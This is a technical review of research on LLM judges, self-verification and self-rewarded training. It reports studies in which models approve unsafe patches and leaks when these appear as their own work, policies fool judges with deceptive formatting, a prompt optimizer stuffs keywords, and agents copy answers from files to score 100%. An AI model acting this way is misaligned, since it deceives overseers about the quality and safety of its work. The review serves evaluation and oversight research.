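The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. The majority of a panel of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

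People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers and the right choice is known. The panel's majority vote scored 92.7% there, less than the best single judge's 95.5%, but a developer would need labelled examples to find out which judge is best.

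Choosing models from different companies barely reduced the correlation. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking all nine judges to reason in writing raised the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.456.

Larger samples of models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

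In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

A model can accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake itself, even if it has no bias towards its own work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever it matched the grading model's own wrong answer.

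### Using a second model

A second model can check work better than the model that produced it. Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. Accuracy improved least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the solver's.

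Training models to reason widened this difference. It made Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other model families' answers, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The researchers suggest that reasoning models gain little from checking their answers again because they already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models did this in 96% of their outputs and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that misses an error while solving may well miss it again when it rechecks the answer.

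Checking helped more with mathematics, logic and Sudoku than with factual questions. A model can check a Sudoku grid without being able to solve the puzzle, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as answering the question. For example, if a model hasn't learned which time unit a library uses, prompting it to review its code more carefully won't help.

These results are compatible with Kohli's because a checker from another family still shares many of the solver's errors, though a solver checking itself shares nearly all of them. But Lu and colleagues tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Different models' errors become more alike as accuracy rises, so a second model may help less among the strongest models.

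### Preference for familiar text

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to a preference for that writing. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri traced the preference to familiarity. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it.

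Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a comparison using only questions that the judge got wrong. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time and for a similarly capable model's wrong answers 37% of the time, only the difference of 3 percentage points counts as self-preference. The rest reflects how hard the questions are to judge.

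Later tests differ in how much self-preference they find after such corrections. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten recent judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored their own work significantly higher than other models' work. Two scored their own significantly lower, and five showed no clear difference. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

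*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a different result on medical answers. It compared each judge's ranking of its own answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer, so the quality of the answer could not explain the difference. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding the names does not reduce the bias.

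A judge could rank its own answer highly without recognising it as its own. If a model treats caution and detail as signs of a good medical answer, it will write answers with those qualities and also score them highly. This would explain why names matter so little, and it fits Goel and colleagues' finding that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, as well as to their own output.

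Little evidence suggests that self-preference is the main problem for agents. In Kaddour and colleagues' small comparison of patches, Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own.

### The same action, judged as the model's own

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model becomes more lenient when an action appears as its own earlier work. They call this self-attribution bias. The action and the judge stay the same, and only its place in the conversation changes:

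- **Fresh context:** a new conversation begins with a user message that contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears in the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In one task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench issues and rated their correctness. In another, the researchers added code comments containing fake instructions from the maintainers to do something unsafe, such as use an insecure database query. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch. Other tasks involved phishing messages and an email assistant that could leak confidential documents.

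The tests that came with the SWE-bench issues showed which patches worked, so the researchers could calculate AUROC for the correctness ratings.

| Where the patch appeared | Model's own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | Not given |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model rated a randomly chosen failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time in a fresh context, but about 11% of the time when it rated each patch in the response that produced it. AUROC fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones.

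In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large increases in the risk rating were five to ten times less common than large decreases.

Telling the judge who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings stayed within about half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the judge was told that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing at all. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias either.

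The bias did not appear in every combination of model and task. Seven of the ten models rated ready-made essays on ethical questions as more harmful on average, not less, when the essays were presented as their own. The tests used short conversations, so the size of the effect after hundreds of agent steps is unknown.

#### Why tests on fixed examples miss the effect

Developers often test a judge on a stored set of examples so that every version of the judge can rate the same ones. Suppose a developer collects 500 patches written by people and other models, and inserts each one into the conversation as if the judge had written it. No failing patch scores above 6 out of 10, so the developer decides to approve any patch that scores 7 or more. In real use, the model rates patches that it has just written. If it scores failing patches two points higher than it did in the test, the developer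 will approve some of them.

When Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches, ratings were inflated most when the judge and author were the same model. The stored test uses the same prompt but leaves out this condition, which matters most, because it inserts a patch the model didn't write into the model's turn. It is therefore a poor substitute for on-policy testing, in which the model rates output it has just produced.

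The paper is inconsistent about which model judged the patches in the AUROC comparison. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but according to a caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the table's two columns come from different judges. This would not affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, because both figures come from a model rating its own patches.

#### Why 0.99 fits with near-chance results elsewhere

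AUROC depends on the patches as well as the judge, so an AUROC of 0.99 doesn't necessarily conflict with the near-chance results that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches. A failing patch is easy to rank below a working one if it misreads the issue, but much harder if it looks right and misses one case.

Khullar and colleagues gave models the relevant files and had them write each patch in a single pass. They chose issues that a weaker Llama model had failed to solve, so the set was not trivial. Kaddour and colleagues had agents work through larger coding tasks in many steps. Such agents have more chances to remove obvious mistakes, so their remaining failures are harder to detect.

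The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment were separate copies of the model, so self-attribution can't explain their overconfidence. A fresh context therefore removes only part of the problem.

### The self-correction blind spot

Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating. An agent must also notice mistakes when nobody asks it to check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. One error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as

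1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when an error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in the model's own answer. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or 33%. Across 14 open models that did not use extended reasoning, the average blind spot over three sets of problems was 64.5%.

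These models could often have corrected the error but did not. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. On the mathematics problems, it raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. Common collections of instructions and model answers rarely show a writer making a mistake and correcting it, but examples of extended reasoning often do. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

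Tsui also shifted Llama's internal activity towards the pattern that appears when an error is in the user's message. This raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Where an error appears in the conversation therefore influences whether the model corrects it.

Most of the errors in these tests were artificial, and many were very easy to spot. When Tsui showed three small models errors that they had really made, placed in a user's message, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Those are the errors the models demonstrably could have caught, and they may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest. The 64.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how many ordinary mistakes models would correct if the mistakes appeared in a user's message instead of their own output.

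Extended reasoning nearly removed the blind spot but did not reduce self-attribution bias. The two tests measure different behaviour. Reasoning models have learned to stop and reconsider while working towards an answer, but this does not necessarily make them stricter when a user asks them to rate work they have already finished.

### Earlier errors in the context

An uncorrected error also stays in the history that the model reads before each later step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested whether such errors cause new ones. The model received a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

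The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Every version of the conversation was the same length, so length could not explain the difference.

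Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too became less accurate as errors accumulated. This is probably because language models learn to continue the text they are given, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

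Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not affected by errors in their earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong. They worked out each turn from scratch, without referring to their earlier answers. The harness had also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, which may have helped.

Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less effective. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better for Gemma. Dropping older turns suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but a coding agent may need an instruction from 80 steps ago.

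The same researchers read failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% in the simulated web shop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled this pattern. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it is stuck rather than because its history misleads it.

### Dropping right answers when challenged

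A model can also give up a correct answer too easily. In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers and then challenged each reply, whether right or wrong. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

| Model | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
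|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 points |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 points |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 points |

All four models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes were not random. As with the corrections that Tyen and colleagues studied, their accuracy still fell because most of their first answers were already right.

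The effect also depended on wording. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9, though the second version adds only the user's disagreement and no evidence about the answer. Additional training on artificial conversations of this kind reduced one small model's drop in accuracy by 60%.

All ten models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates should not be applied to current models. There is some evidence that newer models are also too critical of their own work. Seven of the ten newer models that Khullar and colleagues tested judged essays more harshly when these were presented as their own. But no user had challenged those models, so the result doesn't show how often they would abandon a right answer under pressure.

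Automatically asking an agent "Are you sure?" at the end of a task is therefore a poor safeguard. The agent tends to judge its mistakes too favorably when they appear in its own earlier turn, and the question may lead it to change work that was correct.

### Which remedy fits which cause

A fresh context is the simplest remedy for self-attribution bias. The harness copies the action and the evidence into a new conversation and asks for a verdict there. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may already benefit from this, because one agent's output reaches the next as a message from outside. A fresh context also leaves out earlier errors, unless the harness copies them across in a summary. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the processing of the existing conversation. The new judge may also lack details it needs, such as a restriction the user mentioned early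 on.

A fresh copy of a model has the same knowledge and preferences as the original, so a different model is a better choice when those are the likely cause of the misjudgment. Lu and colleagues' results favour a model whose solutions differ from the solver's, and a developer can measure that difference on past tasks. Kohli's correlations show that the company behind a model is a weak guide to how much it differs from another. If the average correlation between judges in the nine-judge panel fell from 0.39 to 0.20, the panel would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

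If none of the available models has a fact, only new evidence can supply it. Running the login code would show that sessions expire at the wrong time, even if every model is wrong about the library. A sound verifier also provides evidence for the rules it covers. Tests that the agent writes itself are weaker evidence, because a test written on the same mistaken assumption that the library measures time in seconds will pass.

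Access to evidence doesn't always make a judge much better. In Qiu and colleagues' data-analysis experiment, the gain was small. The judge still has to choose a check that would expose the error, and it may choose badly if it shares the agent's mistaken assumption.

Developers also have to decide when to seek outside evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that calls a logic-checking program when five models split three to two, where one more vote could change the result. But in Kohli's panel, about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong, and a system that calls the program only when models disagree would never check those cases. Checking a random sample of unanimous verdicts as well would show how often the models are wrong together.

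## Training agents on rewards they assign themselves

When an agent reviews its work with a judge that shares its mistakes, each shared mistake leads to one wrong verdict. Using the same judge to supply rewards in training can teach the model to repeat the mistake. Developers take this risk because ordinary rewards depend on correct answers, which people have to produce or check. That work is expensive and gets harder as models approach expert ability.

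### Three ways to produce the reward

A self-rewarded training loop has four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each task.
2. The model, or a program that reads its output and probabilities, gives each attempt a reward without consulting a correct answer.
3. GRPO or a similar method trains the model on these rewards.
4. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the loop repeats.

Write r(x, y) for the reward that attempt y earns on problem x. In the simplest version, a model grades the attempt:

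r(x, y) = 1 if the judge accepts y as a solution to x, and 0 otherwise

The judge can be the model in training or a fixed copy of it. A well-known early example is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta. According to *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), the model judged its own answers to produce data on which of two answers is better, and training on this data improved its benchmark results.

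A certainty reward needs no verdict. A program reads the probabilities the model assigned while writing the attempt, and rewards it for being sure:

r(x, y) = −(1/n) Σ H(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and the entropy H measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token, so the reward is highest when the model does this at every step.

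An agreement reward compares attempts with one another:

r(x, y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer among the N attempts, and 0 otherwise

Suppose eight attempts at a mathematics problem give the answer 42 five times and 36 three times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so GRPO gives each "42" attempt a credit of +0.77 and each "36" attempt a credit of −1.29, even if 36 is the correct answer.

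### Sharpening

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that certainty and agreement rewards both lead to sharpening, in which the model becomes more certain of the answers it already favoured. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning training on tasks with checkable answers.) The paper's theory does not cover rewards from a judge.

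The argument starts from the usual penalty β for moving away from the current model. If p is the probability of the majority answer, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, the formula raises an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97, whether or not the answer is correct. A real training step produces only part of this increase. He et al. prove that the probability still approaches 1, provided the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more likely.

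Sharpening therefore helps if the model's most frequent answer is right on most questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gives one of them 60% of the time.

| Questions on which the favourite is right | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after complete sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 30% |

In the first row, the model could reach 70% without training by answering each question many times and taking a majority vote. After training, it reaches the same accuracy in a single attempt.

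He et al. also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

In a larger experiment, the same model trained on about 17,000 problems with majority-vote rewards. At first, its accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose at least as much as it did with rewards based on the correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising, which is an example of reward hacking, where training raises the score without improving the work.

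The researchers tuned the settings for five self-rewards, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings they found, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or four passes through the problems.

How a model failed depended on the reward. One certainty reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Rewards that average certainty over the tokens led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text easily. Majority voting was among the slowest rewards to fail.

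#### The number of problems

He and colleagues trained the model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems and failed with 512 or more. When they repeated the smaller runs with different random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. They suggest that a model can memorise a few problems without changing much overall. After 600 steps, a standard measure of how far the model had moved from its starting point was twice as high with 512 problems as with 32.

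A model can therefore train fairly safely on a small set of unlabelled questions that it is about to answer. Training on 40 competition problems raised accuracy on those problems and on a separate set, and accuracy did not collapse on either.

Another result makes such gains harder to interpret. The researchers trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, but its accuracy on two other problem sets still improved, even though those rewards can't have taught it correct solutions. The paper cites earlier research in which the first gains came from learning the expected answer format, which could explain part of the improvement.

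He et al. also propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with correct answers. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote rewards gained more from that training. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. The paper presents the test as needing no correct answers, but measuring collapse requires them, because the paper defines it as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match the true ones.

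#### Checking instead of voting

Self-verification worked better in Countdown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24 in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only a short calculation. When He and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models judge their own solutions, both became much more accurate than with a certainty reward.

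About 200 steps into training, the models' verdicts became less accurate as training exploited their errors. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles solved kept rising. The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-trained version of the smaller model started above 60% and passed 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the version without instruction training learned with only one of them.

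The paper groups self-verification with external rewards, such as those from compilers and proof checkers, and argues that both stay reliable as the model improves. Compilers do stay reliable, because training the model doesn't change them, but a model that checks its own work may become easier to fool.

### How three votes reinforce a wrong answer

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the effect of majority voting for a question with two possible answers, A and B. The model answers A with probability p. Training changes the logit z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which rises as A becomes more likely.

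The model answers three times, and each answer that agrees with the majority earns 1. In REINFORCE, a basic training method, a rewarded A changes z in proportion to 1 − p, and a rewarded B changes it in proportion to −p. The average change therefore depends on how often each answer is in the majority:

- The model gives A with probability p, and A is in the majority unless both other answers are B. The chance of that majority is 1 − (1 − p)².
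- The model gives B with probability 1 − p, and B is in the majority unless both other answers are A. The chance of that majority is 1 − p².

Combining these gives the average change, or drift:

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²]

F = p(1 − p)[p² − (1 − p)²]

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose A is wrong and the model gives it 60% of the time. Then the drift is F = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is positive, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. With a step size of 1, one average update raises its probability from 60% to 61.1%. The probability of a correct answer that also started at 60% would rise by the same amount.

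The drift is 0 when p is 0.5, because neither answer has an advantage. It is strongest when p is about 0.79 and shrinks as the model approaches certainty.

### Collapse across many problems

This formula describes one question at a time, so it can't explain why training fails when there are more questions. In the worst cases, a model ends up giving the same answer to every question, including those where it originally favoured another.

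Ding attributes this to the parameters that problems share. In the simplified model, the logit of problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only the answer to problem i, while v affects the answers to all the problems. In a language model, v could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. The coupling, λ, sets how strongly v affects each answer.

Training then changes each logit at a rate of

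(η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

where η is the step size and N is the number of problems. The first term sharpens each problem's own favourite answer. It gets weaker as N grows, because each problem comes up less often in training. The second term moves all the problems in the same direction, and its strength doesn't depend on N.

If half the problems favour A and half favour B equally strongly, their effects on v cancel. But random sampling will tilt v slightly, say towards A. This tilt strengthens the drift on problems that favour A, and it brings problems that favour B closer to 50–50, where their drift is weaker. The effects no longer cancel, so v moves further towards A.

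This feedback works only while the model is undecided, with probabilities between about 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, the drift gets weaker as confidence rises, so a small tilt shrinks. The outcome depends on whether the model becomes certain of its answer to each problem before the shared tilt grows large enough to change answers. With more problems, the model takes longer to become certain of each answer, so the tilt has more time to grow.

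Ding estimates the number of problems at which the tilt wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a)))

Here δ is the size of the initial random tilt, a is the initial logit of the favoured answer, and F* is the maximum drift, 0.0962. Suppose δ is 0.01, λ is 0.2 and a is 0.5:

1. A logit of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.622.
2. The drift is F(0.5) = 0.622 × 0.378 × 0.245 = 0.0576.
3. The logarithm of 0.0962 / 0.0576 is 0.514.
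4. N_c ≈ ln(100) / (0.04 × 0.514) = 4.605 / 0.0206, or about 224 problems.

This result falls between the 128 problems that were safe in He and colleagues' experiment and the 512 that were not, but the match is weak evidence because the inputs here are arbitrary. For example, halving λ to 0.1 would raise the result to about 896. The formula is also approximate, and solving the simplified model's equations numerically with the same inputs gives about 175 problems.

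The idea of a shared tilt has some experimental support. Ding trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to identify which half of a six-digit number had the larger digit sum. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding one back made it collapse. But measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether a network would collapse in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that seemed safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

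A possible remedy is to reward the model for balancing its answers across problems. This stopped the Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

### Agents that score their own steps

Most agents can't use majority voting because two successful attempts at fixing auth.ts, for example, may take different steps and produce different code. They can score their own steps instead, without a separate process reward model. The three methods in this section also use the true outcome of each attempt.

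#### Self-Guide

*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Self-Guide. Before each action, the agent reviews its latest step in light of everything so far, writes a short reason, and labels the step positive, neutral or negative. It reads this assessment when choosing its next action.

In training, the labels are worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the reward for the whole attempt is

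R = R_env + w × (sum of the label scores)

R_env is the outcome reward from the environment. The weight w is 0 for the first 40 training steps. It rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70, and then falls back towards 0 by step 80.

The schedule matters because the agent's own labels can outweigh the reward for completing the task. An ALFWorld attempt can last 50 actions. If the agent labeled all 50 positive, it would add 5.0 to its reward at full weight, five times what it gets for completing the task.

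Wang and colleagues tested different schedules with Qwen3-1.7B in the simulated web shop:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Environment reward only, no assessments | 32.0% |
| Assessments written and rewarded from the start | 39.7% |
| Assessments written but never rewarded | 49.2% |
| Rewarded after a delay, without the later reduction | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than never rewarding them, because the agent's early judgments were unreliable. Writing the assessments accounted for 17.2 of the 24.3 percentage points gained in total, though part of that may come from the extra reasoning the agent does each time it writes one.

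The full method also did better than the environment reward alone on household tasks and science experiments, and with two larger models. With the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, success on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 83.6% to 95.3%.

#### Evaluate-as-Action

*Evaluate-as-Action* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-scoring to agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After every search, the agent must comment on the results and rate them from 0 to 10. A program then returns one of three fixed messages based on the rating, such as advice to search again after a low score or to rely on the results after a high one. The program doesn't check the results, so its advice is only as reliable as the agent's rating.

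The reward for the attempt measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and is 0 if the agent skips an evaluation. GRPO turns this reward into a credit A for the whole attempt. The ratings then decide how strongly that credit applies to each search:

credit for a search = A × max(1 + λs, 0.000001)

Here s is the number of standard deviations the rating is above or below the average for the attempt, and λ = 0.1 + 0.4 × (rating / 10).

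Suppose an agent makes two searches and rates them 8 and 4. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, so s is +1 for the first search and −1 for the second. The multipliers are 1.42 and 0.74. The searches get credits of 1.42 and 0.74 if A is +1, or −1.42 and −0.74 if A is −1.

High ratings therefore can't turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one, and giving every search the same rating has no effect. But if an agent finds the right page, correctly rates it highly and then misreads it, the formula gives that good search the largest penalty.

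Tests on four sets of questions that require several searches gave these results for a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No evaluations | 33.5% |
| Evaluations, but no effect on credit | 39.8% |
| Evaluations that adjust credit | 41.0% |

As with Self-Guide, having the agent write evaluations helped more than using them in training. The gain of 1.2 points from adjusting credit is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives the full method's score as 40.1%. Before reinforcement learning, the agent trained on 2,000 examples that a larger model had written in the required format. Without them, the full method scored only 17.1%.

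#### SELAUR

*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities instead of asking it for a rating. It combines three measures: entropy, how far the chosen token's probability falls below 1, and how close the probabilities of the two most likely tokens are.

A successful attempt keeps its normal reward. In a failed attempt, each step earns

0.95 × uncertainty

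with uncertainty scaled so that a failed step always earns less than a success. The attempt as a whole also earns a reward for its average uncertainty, with later steps counting more. This is the reverse of a certainty reward, and the aim is to encourage exploration where the agent has not yet found a solution. The true outcome decides which rule applies.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with SELAUR had a success rate of 76.6% in the web shop, compared with 67.6% for an existing method that gives credit to individual steps. In ALFWorld, the rates were 89.1% and 88.3%. The ALFWorld figures are all multiples of 1/128, so this difference is apparently a single game.

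In the web shop, using entropy alone gave 72.7%, while using only the gap between the top two tokens gave 63.3%, which is worse than the existing method. Giving failed attempts negative rewards instead of positive ones reached 75.4%, close to SELAUR's 76.6%. Since rewarding uncertainty and penalising it worked almost equally well there, exploration may not be the main reason for the gain, although the negative rewards did worse in ALFWorld, at 85.2%.

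### How training and search exploit the judge

When the reward isn't checked against true outcomes, training can exploit the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and a model solves half its problems. Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts 95% of the time, it can almost double its reward by writing only those instead of solving the problems.

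Simonds and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation in Countdown. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on verdicts from a fixed copy of itself, which saw only the final answer. They tried four prompts for this judge, and with each one it rejected nearly all wrong answers at first. As training continued, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted under three of the prompts by using misleading calculations and deceptive formatting. The judge's rewards stayed high while true performance fell.

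The fourth prompt, which gave the most explicit instructions for checking an answer, kept working throughout training. Accuracy rose by about 20%, about as much as with a program that checked the arithmetic exactly. Like Bohnet and colleagues' planning critiques, the judge worked much better when its prompt spelled out the checks. But the researchers developed this prompt through revisions meant to reduce false acceptances, which requires some way of knowing which answers are wrong.

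Training can help even when the judge makes mistakes. On simple calculus problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, and the model still improved. But the share of wrong answers it accepted rose gradually during training.

In another experiment, the model wrote its own practice problems, solved them and graded the results. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, a calculus competition. The paper describes this as an 8% improvement that surpassed GPT-4o's 42%. But the exam has only 20 questions, so the lead over GPT-4o is less than one question.

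GPT-4o was harder to fool as a judge and less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. When its verdicts were used as rewards, a stronger 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 67% on the same exam. A judge can therefore help train a model that solves more problems than the judge does, at least where checking is easier than solving.

#### Gaming a judge by rewriting prompts

The same problem can occur without changing a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrite an agent's instructions and keep the highest-scoring version. Most of these agents reviewed contracts.

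In one system, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The program that rewrote the agent's instructions detected that the judge favoured certain keywords, and added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage containing many of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding problems in contracts.

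Other parts of the scoring system also failed. A program meant to improve the instructions for a judge of code quality instead replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 each time. These defaults happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's original ratings were, so the system selected the broken instructions as the best version.

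Some agents found the answers in saved files and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when they had no access to the files. One case exposed the copying because its official answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a warning.

Wahi also recommends fixed checks that can overrule a model's approval. For example, a program can reject new instructions if they change the required output format or lower the pass rate. These checks reduce the damage from mistaken approvals but don't make the model's judgments more accurate.

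Rewriting the code judge's instructions didn't help much either. The judge's scores initially matched the reference scores exactly for 25 of 54 code repositories, and four rounds of changes to the scoring guide never raised that number. It reached 28 when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. However, another model had produced the reference scores for 39 of the repositories.

### Training the evaluator to be accurate

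A fixed judge can also limit how far a model improves. Simonds and colleagues suggest that this is why their self-graded model stopped improving on calculus, and they recommend training the judge alongside the model. The judge then needs feedback on its own accuracy. Hathidara, who trained agents to predict their own success, used the true result of each attempt as that feedback.

Self-Guide trains the evaluator more indirectly. Training makes an assessment more likely when the attempt it belongs to earns a high reward, which depends at least partly on success. To test whether the assessments improved, Wang and colleagues kept the acting model fixed and gave it assessments from successively later stages of training, and its results steadily improved.

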